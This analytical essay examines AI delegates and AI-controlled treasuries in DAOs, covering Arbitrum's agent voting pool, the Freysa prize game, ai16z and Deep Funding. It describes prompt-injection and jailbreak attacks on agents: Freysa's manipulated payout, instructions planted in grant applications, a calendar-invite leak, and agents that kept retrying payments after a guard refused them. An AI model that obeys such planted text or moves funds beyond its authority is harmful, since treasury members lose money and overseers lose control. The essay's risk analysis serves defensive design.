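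Few other projects have got further. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey with data updated to September 2026, classified 855 projects that combine AI and blockchains. Ten described agents that take part in governance. Those ten, excluding one general-purpose blockchain, had a combined market value of $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all 855. The count relies on the projects' own descriptions, so some of the ten may not have a working voting agent.

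Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a more detailed design in February 2026. Each member would have a personal model, or "steward", that infers the member's views from past statements and behaviour and votes on routine matters. It would consult the member on important matters when it is unsure how they would vote. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he sees a shortage of attention as the main weakness of DAOs. He also rejected AI as the government, which he thought "leads to slop when AI is weak" and to disaster when it is strong.

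Buterin's stewards could also evaluate information that members should not see, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw. The model would process the material inside a sealed computation and release only its judgment. According to a report carried by the crypto exchange MEXC, the computation could run in a protected area of a computer chip, or on several computers that process the data jointly while none has access to all of it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would let members prove their right to vote while hiding who they are and how they voted. Sealing the computation would also keep critics from finding out that a confidential document had misled every model that read it.

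### Arbitrum's voting pool

The best record of AI delegates casting live votes comes from Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. In September 2024 its DAO assigned the votes of 7 million of its ARB tokens to a pool run by the company Event Horizon. The arrangement was to last a year. Small holders could join the pool and help direct far more votes than they owned.

For six months, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. The company then let users create an agent by answering a few questions, which took under two minutes, and within two weeks the number of voters rose to 150. Event Horizon calculated that each voter represented about 43,000 ARB, worth around $21,500 at the price it used. This gave each one roughly the same voting power as the DAO's 65th-largest voter.

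That figure is misleading, because the pool voted as a bloc. Event Horizon published these results from inside it:

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed | Pool's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events for early-stage projects | 78 | 12 | For |
| A grants programme | 79 | 17 | For |
| Lower quorum for constitutional changes (feedback before the vote) | 178 | 13 not in favour | Supportive |

If the pool had been split equally, the 17 opponents' share would have been about 1.2 million ARB, but all of it counted in favour of the grants programme. Agents that approved almost everything would also produce large majorities like these.

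The published reasons do not settle the matter. The summary for the grants programme describes supporters who wanted to build a "support network" and opponents who valued community building but thought it too indirect a way to raise the token's value. It closely resembles the summary for the events proposal, so Event Horizon may have mixed up the two. In an earlier vote, the pool opposed a plan to invest part of the treasury, although at most two of the nine voters whose reasons appear in the summary objected to it. Other voters may have given no reason, but members could not have used this record to check whether the pool had followed its voters.

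The pool was also attractive to attackers. If every voter counted equally, eight accounts could control a pool of 15 voters and direct the votes of about $3.5 million in tokens. Event Horizon disclosed a recent Sybil attack, which it blamed on setting the required Gitcoin Passport score too low. It began to monitor internet addresses and gave itself the power to shut down suspicious groups of agents. It also argued that capture would become harder as the pool grew, because honest users' agents would keep voting "in perpetuity". But so would attackers' agents and those that users had forgotten about.

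In May 2025 the research group L2BEAT published its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, which pointed out that members had approved a scheme to involve more people but had never approved a switch to AI. It offered the DAO three choices: keep the 7 million ARB in the pool, cut the amount to 100,000, or end the experiment. One delegate at first wanted to keep the full amount because Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum, but he changed his mind after talking to people who had used or watched the pool. Most delegates who explained their votes in the debate favoured the cut to 100,000.

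Event Horizon supported holding the vote. It had already offered to abstain whenever a ballot was contentious and its pool was likely to decide the result. A group of key-holders could also veto the pool's votes. With both safeguards, the agents could help a proposal reach quorum but could hardly ever change a close result, so the experiment would have been safe mainly because the agents had so little power.

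Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* proposed more AI tools for human delegates. In reply to a separate proposal, *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, the company said nearly all of that proposal's features were already live. Event Horizon compared the owner to an emperor and the agent to a consul, who represents the emperor's interests until told otherwise.

### How well a delegate copies its owner

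Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than ten people voting by hand. The 90% figure was hypothetical, and agents reached 62% in a small classroom test at Stanford.

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, whose authors include Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the test. Thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing how the teachers would use their answers. In class, each student then explained their views to an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The system stored what each agent learned as text and added it to the agent's prompt, with no further training. The agents then voted on the same ten proposals.

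Tossing a coin would match about 50% of the students' votes. That is a weak baseline, because an agent could do better on lopsided proposals by always voting with the majority of the class. The write-up doesn't report how well that rule would have done. Two agents matched all ten of their owners' votes. One student had asked her agent for the questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other had told his to argue with him. Both methods look promising, but with only 30 students it is hard to tell whether the methods worked or these two students were easy to predict.

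The direction of delegates' errors can matter more than their number. Suppose 550 of 1,000 members oppose a grant and 450 support it. If every delegate has a 38% chance of voting against its owner's wishes, whichever side the owner is on, the expected vote is 512 against and 488 in favour, and the grant still fails about three times out of four. Now suppose the delegates represent every supporter correctly but mistake a fifth of the opponents for supporters. The grant then passes by 560 to 440, even though 89% of the delegates vote as their owners wish, close to Event Horizon's hypothetical figure.

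Errors of the second kind are plausible because models readily approved proposals in the European Parliament simulation, and Fulay found that models have default positions. A personal delegate whose owner has told it little must rely on something else, such as these defaults. Members who told their delegates the least would then get the most similar delegates, and the DAO's members would appear to agree more than they do.

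Negotiation can narrow opinion further even if each delegate represents its owner well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes an experiment in which agents, each representing one person's view, proposed statements for the group and ranked them. The method always produced a winner, but it favoured bland statements that nobody objected to. A DAO that used it to draft funding priorities might get a list that everyone accepts but that doesn't rule out any project.

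A list of yes and no votes also does not capture how strongly members hold their views. In a second Stanford exercise, the agents could trade votes for tokens in a mock legislature, and their owners could not intervene. One student's agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected she had taught it her position but not how firmly she held it.

### A thousand copies of one voter

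Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a proposal's code contains a hidden payment. Suppose each of 1,000 voters gets the answer right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 600 will be right, and the chance that the correct answer fails to win a majority is about one in ten billion. If the DAO replaces them with 1,000 copies of one such voter, all 1,000 are right or wrong together, and the majority is wrong 40% of the time.

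Far fewer copies can do nearly as much harm. In this table, all the other voters remain independent and are right 60% of the time:

| Copies among the 1,000 voters | Chance that the correct side fails to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.14% |
| 150 | 10% |
| 200 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 40% |

When the 200 copies are wrong, the other 800 voters must supply at least 501 correct votes, but on average they supply only 480. A model used by a fifth of voters can therefore remove most of the benefit of a crowd. Even if five independent models cast 200 votes each, the majority is wrong 32% of the time, as often as a committee of five people would be. Real models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap.

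Personal delegates are not exact copies, because each one also works from its owner's views. Those views matter most on questions about values and help little when every delegate misreads the same clause of a contract. Human voters are not independent either, since many of them can see the proposer's vote and the running tally before they choose. A fair comparison would measure how often people and delegates make the same mistakes on the same proposals, and neither the Arbitrum records nor the Stanford test does this.

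### Checking, and the provider's influence

A delegate saves time only if its owner reads less. Suppose a DAO holds 100 votes a year and a delegate gets five of them wrong. An owner who reads all 100 proposals to find the five mistakes saves no time. If the owner only answers the delegate's questions, they will prevent mistakes on votes the delegate flags as uncertain but miss the ones it makes with high confidence. Buterin's rule therefore depends on how reliably the model flags the votes it might get wrong.

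Event Horizon let users preview their agent's vote and read its reasons afterwards, but this helps only users who check. One agent in the Stanford legislature voted against all of its owner's preferences and gave no clear explanation. The owner knew because she was in the room watching the screen. Balietti and colleagues add that an agent confined to a DAO may miss changes outside it. For example, a member who lost her savings in a market crash might want the treasury to take fewer risks, while her delegate kept voting for the old policy.

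As owners check their delegates less, the companies behind the delegates gain influence. Suppose delegates built on one model cast 30% of the votes, and an update moves one in ten of those votes from "no" to "yes". This shifts the gap between the two sides by six percentage points, more than the 3.7-point margin by which Humpy's group won at Compound. The model's provider could cause this shift without owning any tokens or intending it, and members may not notice that the model has changed.

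The company that runs the delegates can also influence votes. Event Horizon chose how its agents gathered users' views, what else they read and which groups of agents looked suspicious enough to shut down. An operator with those powers could tilt a vote without changing any ballot, by removing agents that tend to disagree with it. Letting members choose their own models would spread this power, but it could put those with weaker models at a disadvantage. *Training AI to Govern for Us* cites research on negotiation in which smaller models left the people they represented worse off, often without those people realising it.

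### Writing for the model, and paying it

A proposer who wants to persuade 1,000 people has to satisfy readers who notice different things. If most of them rely on one model, the proposer can test drafts on a private copy. Suppose the model would approve one in ten wordings of a weak proposal. A proposer who tests 30 wordings then has a 96% chance of finding at least one that works. Hidden instructions, the usual form of prompt injection, are the crudest version of this attack. A filter that catches them would not catch an honest-looking proposal worded to get the model's approval.

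Event Horizon's agents also read the forum debate, so they saw objections and did not depend on the proposer's sales pitch. But this let anyone with a forum account try to influence them. The company had also taught the agents to write comments, but did not yet post these automatically. If it had, the agents would have been reading one another's arguments, and a few fake agents could have supplied much of the apparent debate. One Arbitrum delegate opposed the switch to AI partly because he thought agents were too easy to fool.

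Votes were already for sale at Arbitrum through LobbyFi, a service that auctions the votes in its own pool. For the ballot on Event Horizon's future, it set an instant purchase price of 2.5 ether, or 0.1% of the value of the tokens behind those votes. A person who sells a vote might take the money and vote the other way. An AI delegate can remove that risk if its owner locks in the vote and lets the buyer inspect the program. An employer or lender could demand the same proof from an unwilling member.

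Vote secrecy conflicts with verification. Members want evidence that their delegates follow instructions, but if they can show that evidence to others, they can use it to sell their votes. The system would have to let a member confirm that her delegate voted as instructed without letting her prove it to anyone else. Even if the ballot is secret, anyone who can see the delegate's settings and run a copy of it can predict its vote.

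Each agent in the Stanford legislature had 100 tokens to spend, and many wasted some by paying other agents to vote the way those agents already planned to. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and used the tokens to win support on the other two. The owner thought this was what he would have wanted, so a ban on trading votes would also have stopped the agent that served its owner best. The tokens had no value outside the game, so the exercise is a poor guide to how agents would behave with a treasury at stake.

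### Human delegates and secret votes

Defenders of AI delegates can reply that members have already lost most of their influence to human delegates. At House of Stake, some delegates built up substantial voting power while abstaining or hardly voting. A human delegate also casts the same vote for every supporter, so if supporters are split 60 to 40 on a proposal, that vote can match at most 60% of them. Personal AI delegates that voted separately and matched their owners 62% of the time would do slightly better. Arbitrum's pool lost this advantage because it voted as a bloc.

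The reply is more convincing when human delegates are absent than when they are good. Members may choose a human delegate because they trust that person's judgment more than their own, and a digital twin that copied the members' first reactions would then serve them badly. Members can also question a human delegate in public and move their votes to someone who reads proposals differently. Switching between digital twins built on the same model would change much less.

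BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* instead proposes that people keep voting, with cryptography protecting their ballots. Nobody would see a tally until the system decrypted all the votes together at 20:00. AI agents could read the data but not vote. The design also uses MACI, which lets voters secretly replace an earlier vote, so a buyer cannot tell whether the vote they paid for was counted.

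Hiding the tally would stop voters from copying the leading side, which is a real problem. But each participant would have to make seven decisions a day, which would take up to two hours, and Buterin thinks attention is scarce. The scheme would also weight votes by the quality of each person's past ethical judgments, so whoever defined "quality" would gain the kind of unelected influence that worries critics of AI delegates. BeTrueCore had not yet built a working version. A DAO could adopt the ballot protections without the rest of the scheme and use them with human voters, personal delegates or both.

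### Who answers for the vote

The law does not treat software as a person, so nobody can sue an AI delegate. Liability has to fall on the people or organisations around it, which may include the DAO's members. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a lending and trading service sued after a hacker stole about $55 million. A federal court in California let their negligence claim go ahead on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its voting tokens were partners. Each partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts.

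Another federal court in California accepted a similar theory at the same early stage in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). It allowed claims against three large investors that had allegedly taken part in running the DAO, and dismissed those against a fourth because the complaint did not show enough involvement. Both courts decided only that the claims they allowed were plausible enough to continue, not that any member owed money.

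In 2023 a court fined Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx's DAO, about $640,000 after nobody appeared to defend it. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator that brought the case, had argued that token holders become members of the association when they vote. On that view, a holder who had never voted could become a member by switching on a delegate, without having read any proposals. However, the court did not order individual voters to pay the fine.

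None of these cases involved an AI delegate. The most natural reading is that an owner is responsible for her delegate's vote as she would be for her own, because she chose the delegate and could have overruled it. If the delegate ignored her instructions, she might have a claim against the operator, though the operator's terms of service could limit it. Responsibility is harder to assign for Arbitrum's pool, because the tokens belonged to the DAO, a group of key-holders held them, users' agents chose how to vote, and Event Horizon ran the agents.

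A DAO can reduce the risk to its members by setting up a legal entity that holds the assets and signs the contracts. House of Stake has a foundation for this. But a foundation does not make a delegate's reasons easier to examine. An applicant who thinks hundreds of delegates misread her proposal would still need someone with the power to reopen the decision.

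## An AI in sole control of the money: the Freysa experiment

In November 2024, a public game called Freysa gave a language model sole control of a cryptocurrency prize. Anyone could pay to send the model a message arguing for the money. If the model decided to release the prize, the money went out with no human check. This made Freysa fully automated, unlike a personal delegate, which casts one vote in a ballot where other members can still change the outcome.

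### The rules and the result

The developers published the game's code and the model's instructions, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the code. The main instruction was never to send the money, whatever anyone said. The prize started at $3,000. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and the fee rose by 0.78% with each message after it, up to $4,500. The prize grew by 70% of each fee. A timer would start if 1,500 messages failed.

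The model turned down players who posed as security auditors and players who made philosophical or emotional appeals. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player got it to release the whole prize of $47,316.05.

Together, the players almost certainly paid more than that. The fee schedule implies about $53,000 in fees over 482 messages, while the size of the prize implies about $63,000. Players paid in ether, and changes in its price may explain part of the gap. The winner paid only $449.22 for the last message, less than 1% of the prize.

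The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, classes the payout as harm to property. The label is slightly odd for a game whose organisers had invited people to try to win the money. It would fit a similar payout from a DAO better, since the members would lose money they had set aside for something else.

The developers soon ran two more games, described in The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. For the second game, they cut the maximum fee to $20 because the high fees had scared players away. A player won $12,920. In the third, players had to get the model to say "I love you". The developers kept the model's instructions secret at first, then revealed them over seven days, and a player won $20,843.

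### Many cheap attempts

A model that withstands 999 attempts in every 1,000 sounds dependable. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. The owner's money is safe only if the model resists every attempt, whoever makes it.

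| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 482 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 38% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To keep the risk of any failure below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the model could fail no more than about once in 19,500 attempts. The Freysa experiment can't show whether its model came close to that rate. If every message had the same chance of succeeding, a first success on the 482nd attempt would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about one in 19,000 to one in 130.

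A thousand attempts is a small number when attempts are free. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest, 839 people made 208,095 attempts to manipulate a model with planted text, or about 248 each.

Real attempts are not independent, though. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written for a prize contest on 14 current models in a simulated bank. With no safeguard other than the model itself, 140 runs ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient. These came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions that supplied the attacks, and a single session accounted for 67 of them. Repeating a weak attack a thousand times therefore gives an attacker far fewer than a thousand independent chances. But a successful attack keeps working until someone notices, and a funding programme that runs for months gives people time to copy it.

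### What fees, caps and delays change

An attacker's expected profit from one attempt is

p × (1−d) × G − c

where G is the payment, d is the chance that someone cancels it in time, and c is the cost of the attempt, including any fee. If nobody can cancel, the attempt breaks even when p = c ÷ G. Freysa's own figures show how much the fee matters:

| Message | Fee | Prize | Chance of success needed to break even |
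|---|---|---|---|
| First message, first game | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| Winning message, first game | $449 | $47,316 | 0.95% |
| Winning message, second game | At most $20 | $12,920 | At most 0.15% |

In the first game the fee grew faster than the prize, so later players needed a better chance of winning to justify paying it. This would have reversed after roughly 790 messages, when the fee would have reached its limit while the prize kept growing. The second game's lower fee limit made even a very unlikely attempt worth paying for.

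A grant programme would normally charge nothing. Take a $50,000 grant, a 0.1% chance of manipulating the model, and $5 worth of effort per attempt:

| Defence | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|
| None | $45 |
| $60 application fee | −$15 |
| Grants capped at $4,000 | −$1 |
| Delay in which staff cancel 95% of manipulated grants | −$2.50 |

Each of these has a weakness. Honest applicants also have to pay the fee, and some of them are volunteers with no budget. The cap fails if one person can apply under 20 names. A delay helps little unless someone has the power to cancel and uses it, as the Compound vote showed.

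An expected loss doesn't deter everyone. Freysa's players kept paying although they were losing money as a group, perhaps because they overrated their chances or enjoyed the game. Fees and delays work partly by discouraging people who calculate their expected profit. A cap on total spending limits the loss regardless of who attacks or why, so it should be a fully automated fund's first safeguard.

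### Instructions planted in applications

Freysa's players had to address the model openly and pay for each message. Applicants to a funding round would find it easier to manipulate the model, because it has to read what they write. On 13 September 2025 Vitalik Buterin called naive "AI governance" a bad idea for this reason. In a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he wrote that if an AI allocates funding, people will add a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) and a demand for all the money "in as many places as they can".

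A model assessing a software project might read the application, the project's website, its documentation, comments in its code and the forum debate. If 200 applicants each control ten such texts, the model reads 2,000 that somebody has a financial reason to tamper with. If applicants tampered with all 2,000, and each attempt had a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. Most applicants are honest, so the real number of attempts would be lower, but a dishonest applicant can make several.

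Buterin was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch. Days earlier, OpenAI had let ChatGPT connect to outside services such as email and calendars. Miyamura showed that a stranger could send a calendar invitation containing instructions, and that ChatGPT might follow them and leak private email when its user asked about the day's appointments, even if the user hadn't accepted the invitation. ChatGPT did require the user to approve its actions, but Miyamura warned that people who see many such requests end up clicking "confirm" without thinking. A treasurer who approves 300 AI-recommended grants in an afternoon could easily do the same, which would make a design meant to combine AI and human judgment close to fully automated.

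Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, replied that developers would solve the jailbreak problem fairly quickly. Another user suggested using smart contracts to restrict the AI's actions and making its reasoning open to audit. Buterin preferred an open market of competing models that a human jury would check.

### Writing to the model's tastes

An applicant can also gain an advantage without planting instructions, by having a language model write the application in a style the judging model rates highly. A filter then has nothing to catch, and the applicant may not think of this as cheating.

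Researchers have found that models used as judges tend to score their own writing above other writing that people consider just as good, a bias called self-preference. Uchibeke cites two papers on such biases. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng report that models can recognise their own text as well as favour it. *Preference Leakage* (2025), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, examines judges that favour the output of models related to them. In these experiments, models scored text written by models, so the results don't show how large the effect would be on grant applications.

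Even a small bonus for style could change which applications are funded. Suppose a fund scores 100 applications, the scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90, and the top 20 receive grants. A five-point bonus would lift an application past about 12 others. An applicant who guessed which model the fund used could earn the bonus by drafting with that model, gaining an advantage over a maintainer who described her work plainly in her own words.

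The advantage would shrink as more applicants used the judge's own model to draft their applications. If everyone did, nobody would have an advantage over the others, and some people who write poorly in English would be better off than before. But the applications would also read more alike, so a judge could learn less about the applicants from their prose. A fund could reduce the problem by scoring facts it can check independently, such as which other programs depend on the software, and giving little weight to the applicant's description.

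AI models are also weak at checking facts. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025) tested 17 models on questions about cryptocurrency markets, where false information is common. The best model scored 67.4% with tools, compared with 80% for people. The models kept using unreliable web searches even when specialised blockchain tools were available. Newer models may do better, but an applicant could exploit this habit by filling the web with praise for a worthless project.

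### How well current models resist

Uchibeke's replay is a partial test of Kannan's prediction. It included some of the strongest models of September 2026, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the part that matters most here, the bank's rules allowed payments to some recipients and forbade the rest. The researcher ran each attack with the model alone, and again with a fixed program that compared every payment with the approved recipients and limits before letting it through:

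| | Model alone | Model and fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments, and no single attack worked on more than five models. Today's models resist nearly all attacks of this kind, with an overall failure rate of about 0.18%. Whether that is good enough depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeded.

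The true risk to a large treasury could well be higher. The contest's prizes totalled $6,500, and people would try harder for millions. The contestants also wrote their attacks for the contest's own agent, so they could not adapt them to each of the 14 models. The contest did not test Buterin's scenario directly, because the attackers talked to the agent instead of hiding text in documents it would later read.

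The fixed check did better because it ignored the conversation and compared the recipient with the list. One family of attacks, which misled models about whether anyone had verified a recipient, produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. The check still let permitted payments through in 25,370 runs. It had no failures, but Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the risk of failure at 0.38% per attacker session. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but released the data so that others can recompute the results.

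A check like this could stop the model from paying a stranger or exceeding a grant fund's limits. But in a funding round every eligible applicant is an approved recipient, and the fund has to choose between them. If an applicant talked the model into a $50,000 grant within the fund's limits, the check would approve it. In the level of Uchibeke's test with the most detailed rules, 79% of the attacks led the model to request a payment, almost always to the approved recipient. The rules permitted these payments, and Uchibeke did not try to judge whether the person asking deserved them.

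In another part of the test, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions told it to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. With no guard in place, payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 runs. With the guard on, models often tried again after a refusal, making 9,385 attempts in 4,960 runs, all of which failed. The models had been told to try, so this isn't evidence that they would exceed their authority unprompted. It does show that a spending limit has to be enforced outside the model, because telling an agent that a safeguard exists won't stop payments if the safeguard is missing or badly set up.

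### ai16z: people behind an "AI-run" fund

ai16z appeared in October 2024, a month before Freysa, on Daos.fun, a platform for raising investment funds. Its name played on a16z, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, and its page described it as "fully managed" by an AI version of him. After Andreessen mentioned it publicly, its market value approached $100 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), before falling by about half.

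The Block also reports that AI management was still a plan. Members would recommend investments, and the AI would weigh each recommendation by the member's token holdings and the quality of their earlier tips. This is closer to a mixed design than to Freysa, although the AI would have made the final decision.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen's crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reports that no fund on Daos.fun was actually run by an AI, and that ai16z belonged to its creator, a developer known as Shaw. Protos points out that whoever holds the private keys to a wallet controls the money, whatever name is on the page, which is useful to remember with any such fund. It also reports that most of ai16z's assets were a token Shaw had created. An investor who thought a machine had chosen those assets on their merits would have missed an obvious conflict of interest.

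The project's own update for 1 November (ElizaOS, 2024) describes more human control. The creator's funds were in a multi-signature wallet, and partners ran the fund's account on X. One investor had held 16% of ai16z and given away most of it to pay for development.

These arrangements were sensible in themselves, since a multi-signature wallet would have stopped Freysa's winner, assuming the signers were paying attention. The problem was the label. Members need to know whom to question when an investment goes wrong, and a person who made the decision shouldn't be able to blame an AI. To tell which kind of fund they are in, members can ask who can sign a payment, who can change the model or its instructions, and who can stop it.

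In their September 2026 survey, Shen and colleagues still counted ai16z among the ten projects that describe AI agents taking part in governance. People also wrote Freysa's instructions and set its fees, but they let the model decide whether to pay.

### When automatic payment might be tolerable

One reason to let an AI pay out funds is the workload. Gitcoin's *AI Agents and Public Goods* argues that people can't process all the information needed to judge who contributed what. Gitcoin has an interest in new ways of running rounds, but Optimism's experience supports the claim. Its voters spent an average of 16 hours on Round 3 and still struggled to judge lesser-known projects. A model that took a minute per application could review the roughly 1,100 in Gitcoin's round 14 in less than a day, and pay a maintainer that week instead of the next quarter.

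Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI than it looks. A model doesn't get tired or skip applications, but it can give different answers to the same text. In 1.8% of Uchibeke's matched pairs of runs, the same model read the same attack but requested a payment in only one of the two conditions, though some of these differences may be reactions to the check's refusals. A model can also repeat the same mistake across applications. If a human reviewer misunderstands what a compiler does, one applicant suffers, but a model with the same misunderstanding would reject every compiler in the round.

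A model has no friends among the applicants and can't take a bribe, which is an advantage in a small community where reviewers and applicants know each other. It may still be biased, either towards machine-written text or by whoever writes its instructions. These biases would be easier to test for than a human committee's, because a fund could submit the same project in several styles or under different names and compare the scores. Members of a committee would notice the repeated submissions.

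Whether the savings justify the risk depends mostly on the size of the payments. Consider two programmes that each give away $500,000 a year:

| | 1,000 grants of $500 | 10 grants of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of human review | $20 each, $20,000 in all | $500 each, $5,000 in all |
| Wrongful grants that would cancel the saving | 40 | Less than one |

With small grants, the AI could make 40 more bad payments a year than human reviewers and the programme would still break even. With large grants, a single extra bad payment would cost ten times what the programme had saved. These figures leave out the loss of good projects that the AI might wrongly reject, which does not appear in the accounts.

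The small programme would still need a limit on its total spending. If it could pay out no more than $10,000 a week, and staff took two weeks to notice a successful attack, the most it could lose would be $20,000. Without the weekly limit, an attacker with enough false identities could take the whole $500,000 in $500 payments. The model should not be able to change the limit or the list of eligible recipients.

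*Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes how ElizaOS, the agent software that grew out of the ai16z project, scores the risk of a proposed transaction and blocks it if the score is worse than a threshold chosen by people. The score uses token performance and market conditions, so it would not show whether a grant application was honest. The survey also found that agents pursuing goals over many steps without instructions for each one were still largely experimental.

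AI agents have little track record of handling more than very small sums. Shen and colleagues examined one system through which agents pay for online services. By September 2026 it had handled 432,913 payments, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. The total was $130,171, and much of that was the same money moving from one address to the next. Wasting a tenth of a cent does too little harm to be worth investigating, so even hundreds of thousands of such payments are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a $50,000 grant.

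Rejected applicants also need a way to appeal. Freysa's losing players had none and didn't need one, because they had paid to play a game whose rules they could read. But if a model rejects a developer's request for money to maintain her library because it misread her code, a person must be able to review the decision and pay her from money held in reserve. The reviewer's time adds to the cost of the automated programme, and that cost rises with the number of applicants who think the model was wrong.

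## Deep Funding: competing models scored by a human jury

Buterin objected to putting an AI in charge of funding because applicants would try to persuade it to pay them. Deep Funding, which he sponsored, is his alternative. Anyone can enter a model that proposes how to divide the money, and a human jury answers a small sample of the questions the models answer. The model whose answers are closest to the jury's then sets all the grants.

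### Predicting an expensive judge

In November 2024 Buterin set out the theory behind this, which he called "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his definition, which is to start from a fact you want to know and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants". The best-known example is a prediction market, where people trade claims that pay according to a later outcome, so prices serve as forecasts. If a claim that pays $1 when a proposal passes sells for 70 cents, traders put the chance at about 70%, and people who never bet can use that figure for free.

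Small markets tend to work badly because few skilled traders will study a question for a few hundred dollars of profit. Buterin expects AI to change this, because a model could study a question cheaply enough that a market with $10 of trading would be informative.

Nobody can observe how much credit a software library deserves, so no natural outcome can settle a bet on it. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin gets around this with an idea he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. People bet on what a trusted but slow and costly human process would decide, and the community runs that process only rarely. Suppose an expert panel costs $500 per decision. Judging 10,000 questions would cost $5 million, but judging 100 of them costs $50,000. Forecasters make money if they predict those 100 decisions well, and because they don't know in advance which questions the panel will judge,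 they have a reason to get all 10,000 right. Buterin calls the result distilled human judgment.

The same idea works as a contest without betting. In *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods uses the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. If several AI models grade all 1,000, she can compare their marks with hers on those 100 and use the closest model's marks for the other 900. This works only if the models cannot see or influence her marks, and if the 100 assignments resemble the rest. Deep Funding has had trouble with both conditions.

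### The dependency graph

Buterin complained that funding rounds had become popularity contests, which less visible projects tend to lose. He suggested tracing credit backwards instead, from each good result to the projects that contributed to it, and then to the projects those depend on. This produces a dependency graph, like the one Optimism used to reward developer tools, with weights for how much credit each project deserves.

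Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding* (2025), define three judgments that the graph needs:

- *Core weights.* How much of the credit for Ethereum belongs to each core project? These weights add up to 1.
- *Originality.* How much of a core project's credit belongs to its own work? They suggest 0.8 for Solidity, the main language for Ethereum's smart contracts, and 0.2 for Brave, a web browser that started from Google's Chromium code.
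- *Dependency weights.* How should the rest be divided among the software that the core project uses? These weights also add up to 1.

A dependency's grant is therefore

fund × core weight × (1 − originality) × dependency weight

In a $100,000 fund, a core project with a weight of 5% would be allocated $5,000. If its originality were 0.8, it would keep $4,000 and pass $1,000 to its dependencies, so a dependency with a weight of 30% would get $300. If its originality were 0.2, the same dependency would get $1,200.

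Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* page reports that the first graph had over 40,000 links and that Buterin's initial sponsorship was $250,000. Models first competed on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and later on Pond, a similar site. Gitcoin's listing for the project describes a contest to weigh 5,000 repositories (online folders of project code), with a leaderboard that relied on 500 spot checks by the jury.

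### How the contest scored a model

Jurors did not assign weights directly. The original tool showed each juror two randomly chosen projects and asked which was more valuable to Ethereum, and by how many times. A model, by contrast, had to submit a full set of weights. The contest then compared the ratio between two projects' weights with the ratio the juror had given:

error = average of [ln(weight of A ÷ weight of B) − ln(juror's ratio of A to B)]²

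The logarithms make "four times as valuable" and "a quarter as valuable" equally far from a tie. They also turn ratios into differences, so a computer can find the best-fitting weights by ordinary least squares.

Suppose jurors say that A is worth 4 times B, B is worth 2 times C, and A is worth 4 times C. No weights can satisfy all three, because the first two answers imply that A is worth 8 times C. Least squares spreads the contradiction evenly. When every pair has one answer, each project's score is the sum of its logged ratios to the others, divided by the number of projects:

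- A: (ln 4 + ln 4) ÷ 3 = 0.92
- B: (ln 2 − ln 4) ÷ 3 = −0.23
- C: (−ln 2 − ln 4) ÷ 3 = −0.69

Undoing the logarithms gives 2.52, 0.79 and 0.50, or about 66%, 21% and 13% of the total. Under these weights, A is worth 3.2 times B, B is worth 1.6 times C, and A is worth 5 times C, so each answer is off by a factor of 1.26.

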